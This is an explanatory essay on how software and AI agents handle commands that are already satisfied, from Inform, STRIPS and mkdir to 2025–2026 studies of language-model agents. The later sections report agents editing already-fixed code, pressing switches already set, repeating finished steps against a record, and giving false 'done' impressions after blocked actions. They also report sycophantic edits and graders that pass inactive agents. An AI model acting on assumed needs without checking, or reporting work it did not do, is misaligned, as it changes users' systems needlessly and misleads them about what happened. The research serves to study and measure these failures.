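Someone who is asked to close a door that is already closed and says "I won't" is probably telling the truth, but sounds defiant. They are not making a complaint in Alston's sense, because they do not allege that anything is wrong with the request. The requester therefore has no reason to suspect a mistake and goes on believing that the door is open.

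"I can't" is an ambiguous complaint. Someone told to close a door that is already closed knows how to close doors and lacks only the opportunity, but whoever gave the command can't learn this from "I can't" alone, and might send a carpenter to repair a door that works. Alston's hearer avoids this misunderstanding by adding that the door is already open.

The reply "It's already closed" gives the speaker a fact to check, usually a welcome one, without agreeing to the command or refusing it. It can still sound like a criticism, since it implies that the speaker was wrong about something they had taken responsibility for. But Alston points out that the speaker need not be to blame. They may have been too careless to look, or they may have had every reason to think the door was open because someone closed it without their knowledge. A hearer who says "What a silly thing to ask" assumes that the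 speaker should have known better.

The speaker's reply to "It's already closed" can also reveal what the command was for. Alston suggests working out what someone meant from which complaints they would accept as relevant. "You're not going out this evening" can be an order or a prediction, and a speaker who was only predicting would dismiss "You have no right to be ordering me around" as irrelevant. A parent who hears "It's already closed" and says "Oh, good" wanted the door to be closed, while an officer who replies "I know, so open it and start again" wanted to see somebody close it.

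## How software has handled requests for what is already so

Programmers have to decide in advance how a program will respond to a request for what is already so. If it is asked to create a folder that already exists, it can stop with an error, continue and say nothing, or continue and report that the folder was already there. Designers have tried all three, and each has a drawback. An error can halt an overnight job when nothing is wrong. Silence can leave the person who made the request believing something false. A notice avoids both problems if somebody reads it, but people tend to stop reading notices that arrive every few minutes.

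### The closed door in a text adventure

In a text adventure, the player types commands such as "close door" and reads what happens. Inform, Graham Nelson's system for writing these games, has a rule called the "can't close what's already closed rule".

According to Inform's *How actions are processed*, check rules establish whether an action makes sense, carry out rules perform it, and report rules tell the player what has happened. For closing, the stages are:

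1. **Check.** One rule stops the action if the thing is not something that can open and close. The next stops it if the thing is already closed.
2. **Carry out.** A single rule sets the thing's state to closed.
3. **Report.** The game prints a message such as "You close the metal door."

If the door is already closed, the action stops at the first stage and the player sees "That's already closed."

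The check is there to keep the game's report true. Without it, the carry out rule would do no harm, since setting a closed door to closed changes nothing, but the game would then print "You close the metal door", which would be false.

The order of the checks also affects what the player learns. Suppose an author includes a door that is painted shut, and marks it as a thing that can't open or close. A player who tries to close it learns only that it isn't something they can close, not that it is already closed.

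Inform sometimes supplies a missing precondition automatically. If the player types "drop hat" while wearing the hat, the game prints "(first taking the hat off)", takes it off and then drops it. No similar rule opens a closed door so that the player can close it. This makes sense because taking off the hat is a step towards dropping it, whereas opening a closed door undoes what the player asked for.

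Inform prints the message only for the player's own actions. If the player tells another character to close a closed door, the same rule stops the action but prints nothing. Authors testing a game can turn on a log of every action. In an example from Inform's manual, a player tries to take a door, and the log marks the action as "failed" and names the rule that stopped it. A command to close a closed door would be logged the same way. The log therefore records a failure where the player sees a friendly notice. This is reasonable, because an author testing the game wants to know which rule applied, not just that the door is already closed.

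### Preconditions and goals in planning programs

Planning programs separate the action from the goal, while "Close the door" combines them. In STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, an action has preconditions and effects. For closing a door, the precondition is that the door is open, and the effects are that it is closed and no longer open. A goal describes a state, such as "the door is closed", without specifying an action.

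The planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one in which the goal holds. If the goal already holds, no actions are needed, so the planner returns an empty plan, which counts as a success. But if somebody skips the planner and orders the program to perform the closing action, the precondition fails and the program returns an error. When the door is already closed, the result therefore depends on whether the request was for a state or for an action.

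An empty plan, which means that nothing needs to be done, is easy to confuse with having no plan. In the programming language Python, an empty list and the value None both count as false in a test. Suppose a planner returns an empty list when a door is already closed and None when the door is jammed open. A program that tests "if not plan, report failure" will report failure in both cases.

People can also use a goal to ask for an event by adding a suitable fact to the description of the world. An engineer testing a fire door could add "the door has closed during this test", which only the closing action makes true. Given a closed door and this goal, the planner will produce a plan to open the door and then close it, which would suit the engineer but not the owner of a household robot.

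### Programs that drop a goal once it is achieved

A planner stops once it has solved its problem, but the programs that researchers call agents keep running, so they need rules for taking on goals and giving them up. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, introduced GOAL, a language for writing such agents, in 2002. The paper observed that earlier agent languages had only "goals-to-do", which are plans of action, and lacked "goals-to-be", which describe the state the agent is to reach.

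A GOAL agent has two stores of sentences, one for beliefs and one for goals. It "believes" whatever follows logically from the first store. The central constraint is that nothing can be a goal if the agent believes it already:

Bφ → ¬Gφ

Here Bφ means that the agent believes φ, and Gφ that it has the goal of achieving φ. GOAL's instruction for taking on a new goal, adopt(φ), is undefined if the agent believes φ. An agent skips any instruction it cannot execute, and its state stays the same. So if an agent believes that a door is closed, an instruction to adopt the goal of having it closed has no effect.

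The agent also skips the instruction if φ is a contradiction, such as "the door is closed and not closed", because adopt(φ) is undefined for contradictions too. An observer who sees only the skip can't tell whether the goal was already achieved or impossible.

Goals with several parts work better. Suppose the goal is that the front and back doors are both closed, and the agent believes that the front door is already closed. It can still adopt the goal, because it doesn't yet believe that both doors are closed. By the rules of the language, it then also has the goal that the back door is closed, but not the goal that the front door is closed. A sensible person would understand the request the same way.

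By default, the agent drops a goal if and only if it believes the goal has been achieved. If the goal was to have the back door closed and the door blows open an hour later, the default rule does not restore the goal. A programmer who wants the door to stay closed has to add an instruction to adopt the goal whenever the agent believes the door is open.

The constraint also causes trouble when the goal is for something to have happened. De Boer and colleagues illustrate GOAL with a shopping agent whose goals include having bought Daniel Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance*. If the user bought that book last year and now wants a second copy for a friend, an agent that believes the book has already been bought cannot adopt the goal of buying it. The programmer would have to describe the particular purchase, for example as "bought for Maria's birthday".

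*Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues, 2014) describes what happens when a KGP (knowledge, goals and plan) agent finds out partway through that its goal has been achieved. In the paper's example, a businessman's electronic assistant has the goal of having a museum ticket by time 10, and its plan has two parts, having the money and buying the ticket. At time 6, it receives a message that state-run museums are giving free tickets that day to anybody who walks in. When it revises its goals at time 8, it deletes the goal and both parts of the plan.

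The assistant treats the goal as achieved, although nobody has given the businessman a ticket, because it has a rule that a free day makes "have a ticket" true. This shortcut works if he visits the museum that day. If he puts off the visit until the next day, he will have no ticket, and the assistant will already have deleted its plan to buy one. Whether a command is already satisfied depends on how the required state is described, and here the description is slightly wrong.

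A KGP agent never selects an action if the goal it serves has been achieved, or if the agent knows that one of the action's preconditions is false. Both rules would stop an agent that planned to close a door that was already closed. If the agent doesn't know whether a precondition holds, it can add a step to find out, such as checking whether the door is open.

The same revision step also deletes goals whose deadlines have passed. Either way, deleting the goal doesn't notify the businessman, who may still be waiting in a queue to pay.

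### Telling the other person

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque asked in *Teamwork* (1991) how a team differs from several people who happen to want the same thing. People acting alone can drop a goal as soon as they believe it is achieved. In a team, somebody who does this silently may leave the others working on it. According to Cohen and Levesque, a team has a joint goal to achieve p only if:

1. the members mutually believe that p is not yet true, meaning that each believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on;
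2. they mutually believe that they all want p to become true; and
3. until they mutually believe that p is true, can never be true or no longer matters, each member keeps at least a "weak" goal concerning p.

A member with a weak goal usually thinks p is still false and wants it to become true. If the member privately discovers that p is already true, impossible or no longer needed, having a weak goal means wanting the other members to know it too.

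Suppose two caretakers are locking up a school, and one finds that the last window on their list is already closed. If she goes home without saying so, her colleague may spend half an hour looking for it. On this theory, she still has to tell her colleague that the window is closed.

The theory only partly fits the case of the night guard. If the manager phones while the guard is at the other end of the building, and he believes her that the vault is open and agrees to close it, they may have a joint goal, in which case he has to tell her when he finds it closed. But if he is looking at the closed vault when she phones, he never shares her belief that it is open. The first condition fails, so they have no joint goal, and under the theory he has no duty to tell her. This seems too narrow, because the manager is equally mistaken in both cases and could make the same bad decisions.

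Keeping everybody informed also takes time. Milind Tambe's STEAM (1997), a program for coordinating teams of simulated helicopter pilots, builds on Cohen and Levesque's theory but does not send every message the theory would require. It weighs the burden of sending a message against the chance that the others don't already know and the harm that could result if they don't. By that standard, the guard should tell the manager, since a sentence on the phone takes almost no effort and a false belief about a vault could do great harm.

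An agent can have a duty to correct false beliefs without being in a team. Jerrold Kaplan's CO-OP, a system from the late 1970s for querying databases in English, was designed to correct people who had only asked a question. In one of Kaplan's examples, someone asks which students failed a certain course in a certain term. If the course wasn't offered that term, an ordinary database returns an empty list, which amounts to "None". That answer is true, but the person will probably conclude that everybody passed. CO-OP would reply that the course was not given that term.

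CO-OP did this by breaking a question into smaller ones. If the full question had an empty answer, CO-OP checked whether any of the smaller ones, such as whether the course was given that term, did too, and reported one that did. Most questions have answers, so people seldom had to read a correction, and they got one when it was likely to matter.

Kaplan called the assumptions that CO-OP corrected "presumptions". A question presumes something if it has only one possible answer when that thing is false. If nobody took the course, the only possible answer to "Who failed it?" is "Nobody", so asking is pointless. Similarly, someone told to close a closed door has no choice about closing it. Replying "Done" would mislead the bank manager much as "Nobody" would mislead the person asking about the course.

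### Error, silence and notice in everyday systems

Operating systems let users choose whether a request for what is already so causes an error. On Unix-like systems, the command "mkdir photos" creates a directory, or folder, called "photos". The Open Group's *mkdir* (2024), the official standard for the command, specifies that the program should return 0 if it succeeds and a larger number if an error occurs. If "photos" already exists, "mkdir photos" causes an error. With the option -p, the program ignores the existing directory and returns 0.

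The -p option is mainly for creating any missing directories along a path, so "mkdir -p photos/2026/may" creates all three if necessary. The standard adds that it is "also useful to ensure that a particular directory exists". So while plain mkdir is a command to create a directory, mkdir -p is close to a command that the directory exist.

Both plain mkdir and mkdir -p can cause problems when the directory already exists. Suppose a scientist's program creates a directory called "results" and then writes its output there. With plain mkdir, the program works on Monday but stops with an error on Tuesday, because Monday's directory is still there. The error is annoying, but it protects Monday's output. With mkdir -p, the program runs on both days, but Tuesday's output may overwrite Monday's.

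Silence can also hide that only part of the required state holds. Another option, -m, sets the permissions of a newly created directory. If somebody uses both options to ask for a private directory, and a directory with that name already exists and is open to everybody, mkdir leaves it open and returns 0. The program treats the command as already satisfied because it checks only whether the directory exists.

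Configuration tools report whether a requested state already existed. Ansible, a widely used tool for setting up servers, takes a list of wanted states, such as "this program is installed" or "this service is started". For each item, it reports "ok" if the machine was already in that state and "changed" if Ansible had to do something. An administrator who runs the same list twice expects to see "ok" throughout the second run. If an item is "changed" again, either somebody altered the machine between runs or the item is badly written. The administrator would miss both problems if Ansible reported only success.

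Smart-home systems have to report to ordinary users rather than administrators. Google's documentation for device makers lists "alreadyOn", "alreadyClosed" and "alreadyInState" among the errors a device can return in reply to a command, so a voice assistant can tell someone that the garage door is already closed. These codes are classed as errors even though the person usually has what they wanted. That hardly matters for a single garage door, but it matters more for a bedtime routine that closes five blinds. If three are already closed, a program that announces every error will report three problems where there are none.

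| Request | Response if it is already so | What the person can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Close door" in Inform | The action stops with a message | The door was already closed |
| mkdir | Error | Nothing new exists, and the name was probably taken |
| mkdir -p | Silent success | The directory exists, but perhaps not with the right permissions |
| Adopting a goal in GOAL | The agent skips the instruction | Nothing |
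| A wanted state in Ansible | "ok" | The machine needed no change |
| A command to a Google smart-home device | A code such as "alreadyClosed" | The device was already in that state |

The right choice depends partly on who or what receives the response. If a program only needs a directory to exist, the command should say nothing when it already does, but a person who believes the directory is new needs to know that it isn't. Ansible's approach is probably the most useful. It counts the case as a success but distinguishes it from a change, so a person can check whether anything changed without programs having to handle the difference.

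### Requests that arrive twice

Computers on a network often send the same request more than once. A browser may ask a server to save a page and lose the connection before it gets a reply. It can't detect whether the request or the reply was lost. If the first request did arrive and the browser sends it again, the second is an already-satisfied command, because the server saved the page after the first.

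*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard for requests on the web, deals with requests for what is already so by defining some types of request as idempotent, meaning that several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one. PUT, which asks the server to store given contents at an address, and DELETE are both idempotent, so a browser can safely repeat them after a lost connection. POST, which websites use to submit forms and place orders, for example, is generally not idempotent, so the standard advises against repeating it automatically.

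Only the intended effect of a repeated request has to be the same. The server may log each request separately or keep a new version of the page each time. The replies can also differ. A server that creates a new page in response to PUT has to reply with the code 201, meaning "created", but if it replaces an existing page, it replies with 200 or 204. If the first reply gets lost, the browser may therefore receive 200 the second time and have no record of having created the page. A person reading these codes could wrongly conclude that somebody else had created it.

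Idempotence is a property of a type of request, whereas whether a request is already satisfied depends on the occasion. "Make the light be on" is idempotent even when the light is off. "Press the light switch" is not, because pressing it twice may leave the light off. Designers who want commands to be safe to repeat therefore prefer ones that name the desired state.

### Where asking for a state breaks down

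This preference for states has worked well for programmers, because a request for a state that already holds counts as an ordinary success instead of a failed precondition. But some requests are for events, and describing them as states leaves out part of what was asked.

Payments are the clearest case. Like "Run the backup", "Pay Anna £20" asks for a new event, even if Anna has received £20 before. Yet a payment program also has to avoid paying twice because of a lost reply. Jena and Dalal (2023), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft standard based on what payment companies such as Stripe and PayPal already do, solve this by giving each intended payment its own label, a long random string called a key. The server handles a request according to its key:

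- If the key is new, the server makes the payment.
- If it has already finished a payment with that key, it returns the earlier result and does not pay again.
- If the first payment is still in progress, it returns an error for the conflict.
- If the key comes with different details, such as another amount, it rejects the request.

The key turns "Pay Anna £20" into something like "Make sure payment number 5731 has happened", which can already be satisfied. A second payment, for another week's work, gets a new key. A clerk deciding whether "Send the invoice" means the invoice that went out yesterday has no such key. The method works only while the server keeps the key, and servers may delete old ones. If a retry arrives after that, the server can't tell that it is a repeat and may pay Anna twice.

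A less obvious problem with events is that Ansible can skip a restart that is still needed. Its setting "started" leaves a running service alone, but "restarted" restarts it every time, because an administrator who asks for a restart wants the event. Administrators often set a restart to happen only after a change. For example, Ansible might restart a web server after changing its settings file, so that the new settings take effect. If a later step fails before the restart, then on the next run Ansible finds the file already correct, reports "ok", and doesn't restart the server. The server can go on using the old settings for months, although every state on the administrator's list holds.

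Stale readings cause trouble even when the request is plainly for a state. GOAL and KGP agents act on their beliefs about the world, and a smart-home hub similarly acts on its record of whether a lamp is on. If somebody has turned the lamp off at the wall, and the hub ignores "Turn on the lamp" because its record is out of date, the lamp stays off. The hub would do better to send the command anyway, since it does no harm if the lamp is already on. That doesn't work for a garage door with a single button for opening and closing, where the hub needs a fresh reading first.

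Even a fresh reading applies only to the moment the program takes it. Fielding points out that a successful reply to PUT implies only that the server did what the client intended at the time it processed the request. Somebody else may change the page a second later.

When several programs make requests at once, a requested state may already hold because another program brought it about, and that can matter. Suppose a museum's entrance counter stands at 5, and two turnstiles each let a visitor through at the same moment. Each reads 5 and sends the request "Set the counter to 6, provided it is still 5." The first request succeeds. The second fails because the counter is no longer 5. The counter is already at 6, as the second request specified, but it includes only the first turnstile's visitor.

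The standard allows a server to reply "success" in such a situation, since the change appears to have been made already. This is convenient when a person saves the same document twice. At the museum, it would leave one visitor uncounted, because the counter should now be at 7. Fielding therefore recommends that servers return an error here. The second turnstile can then read the counter again and send a request to set it to 7.

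Programmers sometimes rely on the same kind of error when they use mkdir to stop two programs from doing a job at the same time. Each program tries to create a directory called "lock". One succeeds and starts work, and the other gets an error and waits. If somebody adds -p to tidy up the script, mkdir succeeds for both programs and both start work, because success now shows only that the directory exists, not which program created it.

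## What language-model agents do when the task is already done

Language-model agents act through tools such as a file editor or a phone's touchscreen. Unlike mkdir or Ansible, they have no fixed rule for handling requests for what is already so. Researchers also had little evidence of what agents do with such requests, because the usual benchmarks (sets of test tasks) gave them work that needed doing. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real bug reports from Python projects, each with at least one test that failed before the bug was fixed and passed afterward.

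Since 2025, researchers have given agents bugs that were already fixed, switches already in the right position and project steps already finished, and the agents often acted anyway.

### Bugs that are already fixed

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the correct repair to each, and gave agents the original bug report. The agents ran on five models: Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B. Because the bugs were already fixed, any change to executable code counted as a failure, but agents could add tests, comments or documentation without penalty.

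The agents made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model, even though they could run the code and see the project's history, where the latest entry was the repair itself. When the researchers removed the history and had the agents install the necessary software themselves, the share of cases in which Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone fell from 65.0% to 50.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini's share fell from 60.5% to 52.5%.

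The wording of the instruction could matter even more. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent left the fixed code alone, with margins of error of about four to seven percentage points:

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
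| Reproduce the bug, and if it is absent, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling agents to reproduce the bug (make it happen again) helped only when the instruction also made clear that changing nothing was acceptable. That instruction did not noticeably reduce the agents' success with real bugs, but it made them worse at dealing with bad repairs.

To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues used 150 tasks in which a weaker model had tried and failed to make a repair. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the broken code unchanged in 70.7% of cases, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 77.3%. With the last instruction in the table, these rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

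So when given only the bug report, both models left broken code unchanged more often than correctly fixed code. This makes it doubtful that Sonnet 4.6's 65.0% measures an ability to recognise a good repair. An agent might leave code unchanged because it has checked that the bug is gone, or just because somebody seems to have dealt with it. The comparison is rough, however, because the 150 tasks were unusually hard. Even starting from the original code, the two models solved only about a quarter of them.

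### Switches that are already on

A needless edit to working code may do no harm, but pressing a switch that is already on turns it off. In *See, Think, Act*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) collected screenshots of switches on phones and wrote two instructions for each, one to turn the setting on and one to turn it off. One of the two asked for the state the switch was already in, and the right response was to declare the task complete. These made up half of the test's 8,184 items.

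When the switch was already in the requested position, GPT-5 chose to press something in 36.1% of cases, GPT-4o in 48.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 60.1%. Among the models with downloadable weights, the rates ranged from 20.7% for Qwen-2-VL-72B to 64.1% for OS-Atlas-7B.

Many of these presses would have missed the switch, because the models were bad at locating it on the screen. GPT-5 would have hit it in 3.0% of cases and OS-Atlas-7B in 28.7%. These hit rates are closer to the harm a user would suffer than the higher figures, which measure the tendency to act. The labels were also imperfect. Wu and colleagues checked 200 by hand and found that 91% recorded the switch's position correctly. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

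*MIST* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken requests to a home assistant, using 10,000 computer-generated conversations. Some requests were redundant, such as asking to turn on a light that was already on. The model received the state of every device in writing, along with an instruction not to perform redundant actions and to tell the user that no action was needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still failed to respond appropriately to 94.0% of redundant requests. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, but Pro failed to give the expected confirmation for 73.0% of ordinary, valid requests.

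Unlike the tests of bugs and phone switches, MIST also assesses what the assistant tells the user. It distinguishes saying that the assistant performed an action from saying that the device was already in the requested state, so "I've turned on the light" is wrong if the light was already on. But the 94.0% includes every kind of wrong reply, so it isn't a rate of false claims.

### Steps that are already finished

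Requests about bugs and switches concern states. Requests for events, such as sending the invoice that already went out yesterday, are harder. In September 2026, Zhang, Kweon and Han gave agents a similar problem in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*

In each simulated project, a user gives the agent a plan for buying something, with steps such as inviting suppliers to bid and obtaining an insurance certificate. Over 44 turns, the user asks for the steps out of order and changes the plan halfway through. The agent has to carry out a step if it is due, and decline if the user has cancelled it or an earlier step is missing. Under the plan, each step happens only once. If the user brings up a finished step without ordering a repeat, the agent should just confirm that it is done. The user does this twice in each project, each time with a new work-order number that makes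 it look like a fresh request.

The agent carries out a step by writing a line containing the step's code and the current work-order number, so a program can check exactly what it did. A project counts as a success only if the agent carries out every step it should and none that it shouldn't.

Zhang and colleagues kept the projects the same and varied how the record of finished steps reached the agent:

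1. With the transcript, the agent sees only the plan and the conversation so far.
2. With the checklist, it also sees an accurate list of which steps are done, due, blocked or cancelled.
3. With directives, a separate program keeps the record and tells the agent on each turn what follows from it, for example that the requested step is already done.
4. With enforcement, the same program also blocks any step that is finished, cancelled or not yet possible.

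These were the success rates for projects with ten steps, with 128 projects behind each figure:

| What the agent received | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Directives | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 98% | 95% |

Showing the agent an accurate record did surprisingly little to stop it from repeating finished steps. In one project, the agent had already obtained the insurance certificate when the user mentioned it again. The agent wrote that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", and carried it out a second time. When it received a directive that the step was done, it confirmed this and did nothing more.

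Agents did better with a list they kept themselves. In the same ten-step projects, Qwen3-235B succeeded 70% of the time with its own list, which nobody verified, and 55% of the time with the accurate checklist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down the state of a task affects an agent's behaviour more than reading it.

Directives work only if the agent obeys them. In a harder set of projects, on turns designed to induce mistakes, Qwen3.6-35B obeyed 85.4% of the directives, Qwen3-235B obeyed 94.8%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro obeyed all of them.

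Agents also succeeded much more often when told that each step happens only once. Without this rule, Qwen3-235B's success rate with the transcript fell from 38% to 27%, and reasoning raised it only to 29%. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in 16 of 32 projects without the rule and in all 32 with it. The agents treated a repeated request for a finished step as a new order. Without the rule, that is not clearly a mistake, because a manager who issues a second work order may well want the work done again.

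Enforcement has a different weakness, because the program blocks correct actions when its record is wrong. A language model helps build that record from the plan and the conversation, so it can contain errors. Across the enforcement tests with Qwen3-235B, agents missed 68 steps that were due, and the program had wrongly blocked 35 of them. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately added errors to the record, success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of about 0.8 errors per project, and to 6% with about 6.5. A single step wrongly marked as done was enough to make a project fail, because the agent could no longer carry out that step.

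The program also sometimes matched the user's requests to the wrong steps when another model had reworded them. Success fell from 100% to 78% with enforcement and from 92% to 58% with directives, but did not change significantly with the transcript or the checklist. An agent that is told a step is already done when it is still due will skip it. This may be worse than repeating finished work, since the user ends up without something they needed.

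Results on other benchmarks were mixed. In simulated airline customer service, enforcement raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54% but made no difference to that of Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely broke the airline's rules. On PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent recognises the cue for a planned action, the strictest form of enforcement lowered Qwen3.6-35B's score from 63% to 55%. It blocked about 22 choices per run, 17 of which the agent should have made. Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcement is worthwhile when agents often make mistakes that can be detected from the record, and harmful when the program's checks are unreliable.

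### What end-state grading misses

Most of these results depend on observing what the agent did, but many benchmarks score only the final state. In τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer service for an airline and an online shop, an agent succeeds if and only if the final database matches a target, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

Let g be the target, s₀ the state at the start and sₙ the state at the end. The agent passes if sₙ = g. If s₀ = g, an agent that does nothing passes, because nothing has changed. An agent that repeats an idempotent action also passes, because the repetition leaves the state at g. Suppose the request is "Turn on the lamp" and the lamp is already on:

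| What the agent does | What it tells the user | Lamp at the end | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the lamp and leaves it alone | "It was already on" | On | Pass |
| Nothing, without checking | "Done" | On | Pass |
| Sends the "on" command again | "I've turned it on" | On | Pass |
| Turns it off and on again | "I've turned it on" | On | Pass |
| Presses a button that reverses its state | "I've turned it on" | Off | Fail |

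The grader gives the first four agents full marks, although only the first found out that the lamp was already on and told the user. It fails only the last agent, whose action left the lamp off.

The τ-bench grader also checks for required words in the agent's replies, but only in some tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reported that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. In one type of airline task, a customer asks to cancel a ticket and get a refund, and the agent should refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. The database should then stay unchanged, but the command was not already satisfied, because the customer hasn't got what they wanted. For both refusals and already-satisfied commands, an agent that does nothing passes if the grader checks only the database. This flaw remained in September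 2026, when *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run passed 5 of the 115 shop tasks.

An agent can miss this easy credit because of how it ends the conversation. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that in published airline results, the grader ran only if the conversation ended in certain ways, such as a transfer to a human. One agent often stopped without triggering the grader. When the researchers graded those runs properly, the agent's accuracy on 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%, mostly because of tasks in which the database only had to stay the same.

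*SMH-Bench* (2026), which has 1,100 smart-home tasks, also requires every device that the user didn't mention to remain unchanged. This catches an agent that turns on the wrong lamp, but not one that repeats the command to the right lamp. One score in MIST compares the state of the home after each turn with the correct state. A baseline that never changed anything got 71.6%, higher than every model with downloadable weights and not far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79.5%. Gloaguen and colleagues counted edits, which distinguishes an agent that changed nothing from one that made a pointless but harmless change. The tests alone could not have done this, because the code passed them from the start.

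Checking whether each action was allowed is stricter, but doesn't solve the problem either. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a finding by Rabinovich and colleagues that, in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the airline's policy even when the final database was correct. In October 2026, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, used a criterion that would catch such violations. With L actions a₀ to a_{L−1}, taken in states s₀ to s_{L−1}, a run τ scores:

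J(τ) = C(τ) × P(s₀, a₀) × … × P(s_{L−1}, a_{L−1})

An agent's score is C multiplied by a P for each action it takes. C is 1 if the agent reaches the goal, or correctly finds that it cannot do so safely, and 0 otherwise. Each P is 1 if the action obeys the organisation's policy and 0 otherwise, so a single forbidden action reduces the score to 0. If the goal already holds, an agent scores 1 whether it does nothing or repeats a permitted action without disturbing the goal.

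Gao and colleagues' system also reviews completed runs to improve the software around the agent. One of its four kinds of review, "goal judgment", uses the request, the policy, the agent's actions and the evaluator's feedback to find runs that stopped too early, goals the agent failed to reach and violations an earlier check missed. It does not look for goals that were already met at the start. With four different models, the whole system raised the share of office tasks completed safely by 5 to 15 percentage points over the best comparable method, but this gain can't be credited to goal judgment alone.

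### Mistaken complaints, stale instructions and false reports

Other experiments offer only indirect evidence because they study related situations. The closest is perhaps a user complaining about code that works. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. When agents first had to record which claims about the code they had tested, the range fell to 23% to 50%. Telling agents to stand firm worked less well, because one model then left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports. These complaints came mid-conversation and concerned the agent's own work, so the agent was also under pressure to agree with a critic.

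Written instructions can be out of date too. Many projects keep instructions for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md, and *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested what happens when this file conflicts with the code. In 20 of 80 runs, the agent Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence stopped the rewriting completely. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, with or without the sentence. This case differs from an already-satisfied command because the code did not yet match the file's instructions.

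Agents also make needless changes when some work is needed. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that in successful repairs, agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while fixing the problem and almost none while looking for its cause. *WorldGUI* (2025) started desktop tasks from unusual states, some of them partly completed, and found that agents performed much worse. An agent has to work out how much of such a task remains to be done, and for an already-satisfied command the answer is nothing.

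*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, in which the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. On average, the models were correct 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% of the time when they should hold back. But agents can have many reasons to hold back, such as missing information, so these figures don't show how agents handle finished tasks in particular.

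Some tasks cannot be completed. The assistants in MIST did badly when a user referred to something that didn't exist, which is like telling someone to close the door in an open archway. All three Gemini models gave the wrong kind of reply in more than 70% of these cases. Impossible tasks also get into benchmarks by accident. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In one case, the task was to show the battery percentage on a simulated computer that had no battery information. They reviewed only runs marked as failures, so their results don't show how often an agent passes without doing anything.

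The clearest figures on false reports come from experiments by Zhang and colleagues. When the agent, Qwen3.6-35B, learned only on the next turn that the enforcement program had blocked its action, 70 of 86 replies gave the impression that it had completed the work. When the program notified it immediately, none of 89 replies did. The cause was a missing notice, which is easy to fix. A false "Done" about a lamp that was already on has a different cause and is harder to detect, because a user who checks will find the lamp on.

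### Why agents act when nothing needs doing

Agents may make needless edits because they don't inspect the starting state. Gloaguen and colleagues used another model to classify what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. Sonnet 4.6 looked at the project's history in 63.8% of the runs in which it left the code alone, compared with 31.4% of the runs in which it made needless edits. The corresponding figures for trying to reproduce the bug before editing were 49.2% and 30.0%. The classifications were not perfectly reliable, but they suggest that checking helps.

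An agent may notice that a task is already done and still act. Told to reproduce the bug and then fix it, Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged that the bug was gone in 79.5% of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5%. When the instruction allowed it to change nothing, it acknowledged this about as often, in 81.0% of runs, but left the code alone in 80.5%. The experiments with phone switches and project steps had similar results. When Wu and colleagues told OS-Atlas-7B the true position of the switch, its rate of needless presses fell only from 64.1% to 61.7%. With the same information, Qwen-2-VL-72B's rate fell from 20.7% to 7.7%.

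Agents may also defer to the user's assumption that something needs doing. This would explain why telling GPT-5.4 mini to edit the code increased needless edits so much, and why mistaken complaints have a similar effect. Gloaguen and colleagues compare this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. But an agent can accept a false assumption without being sycophantic. If it has never looked at the code, a bug report is its only evidence, so it is reasonable to believe the report until it can check.

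More reasoning does not reliably help. GPT-5.4 mini left already-fixed code alone in 61.5% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at its highest, a difference within the margin of error. In the project experiments, reasoning greatly improved Qwen3-235B's results with the transcript, but only when the plan stated that each step happens once. Agents may need to know what counts as success before more reasoning helps them much.

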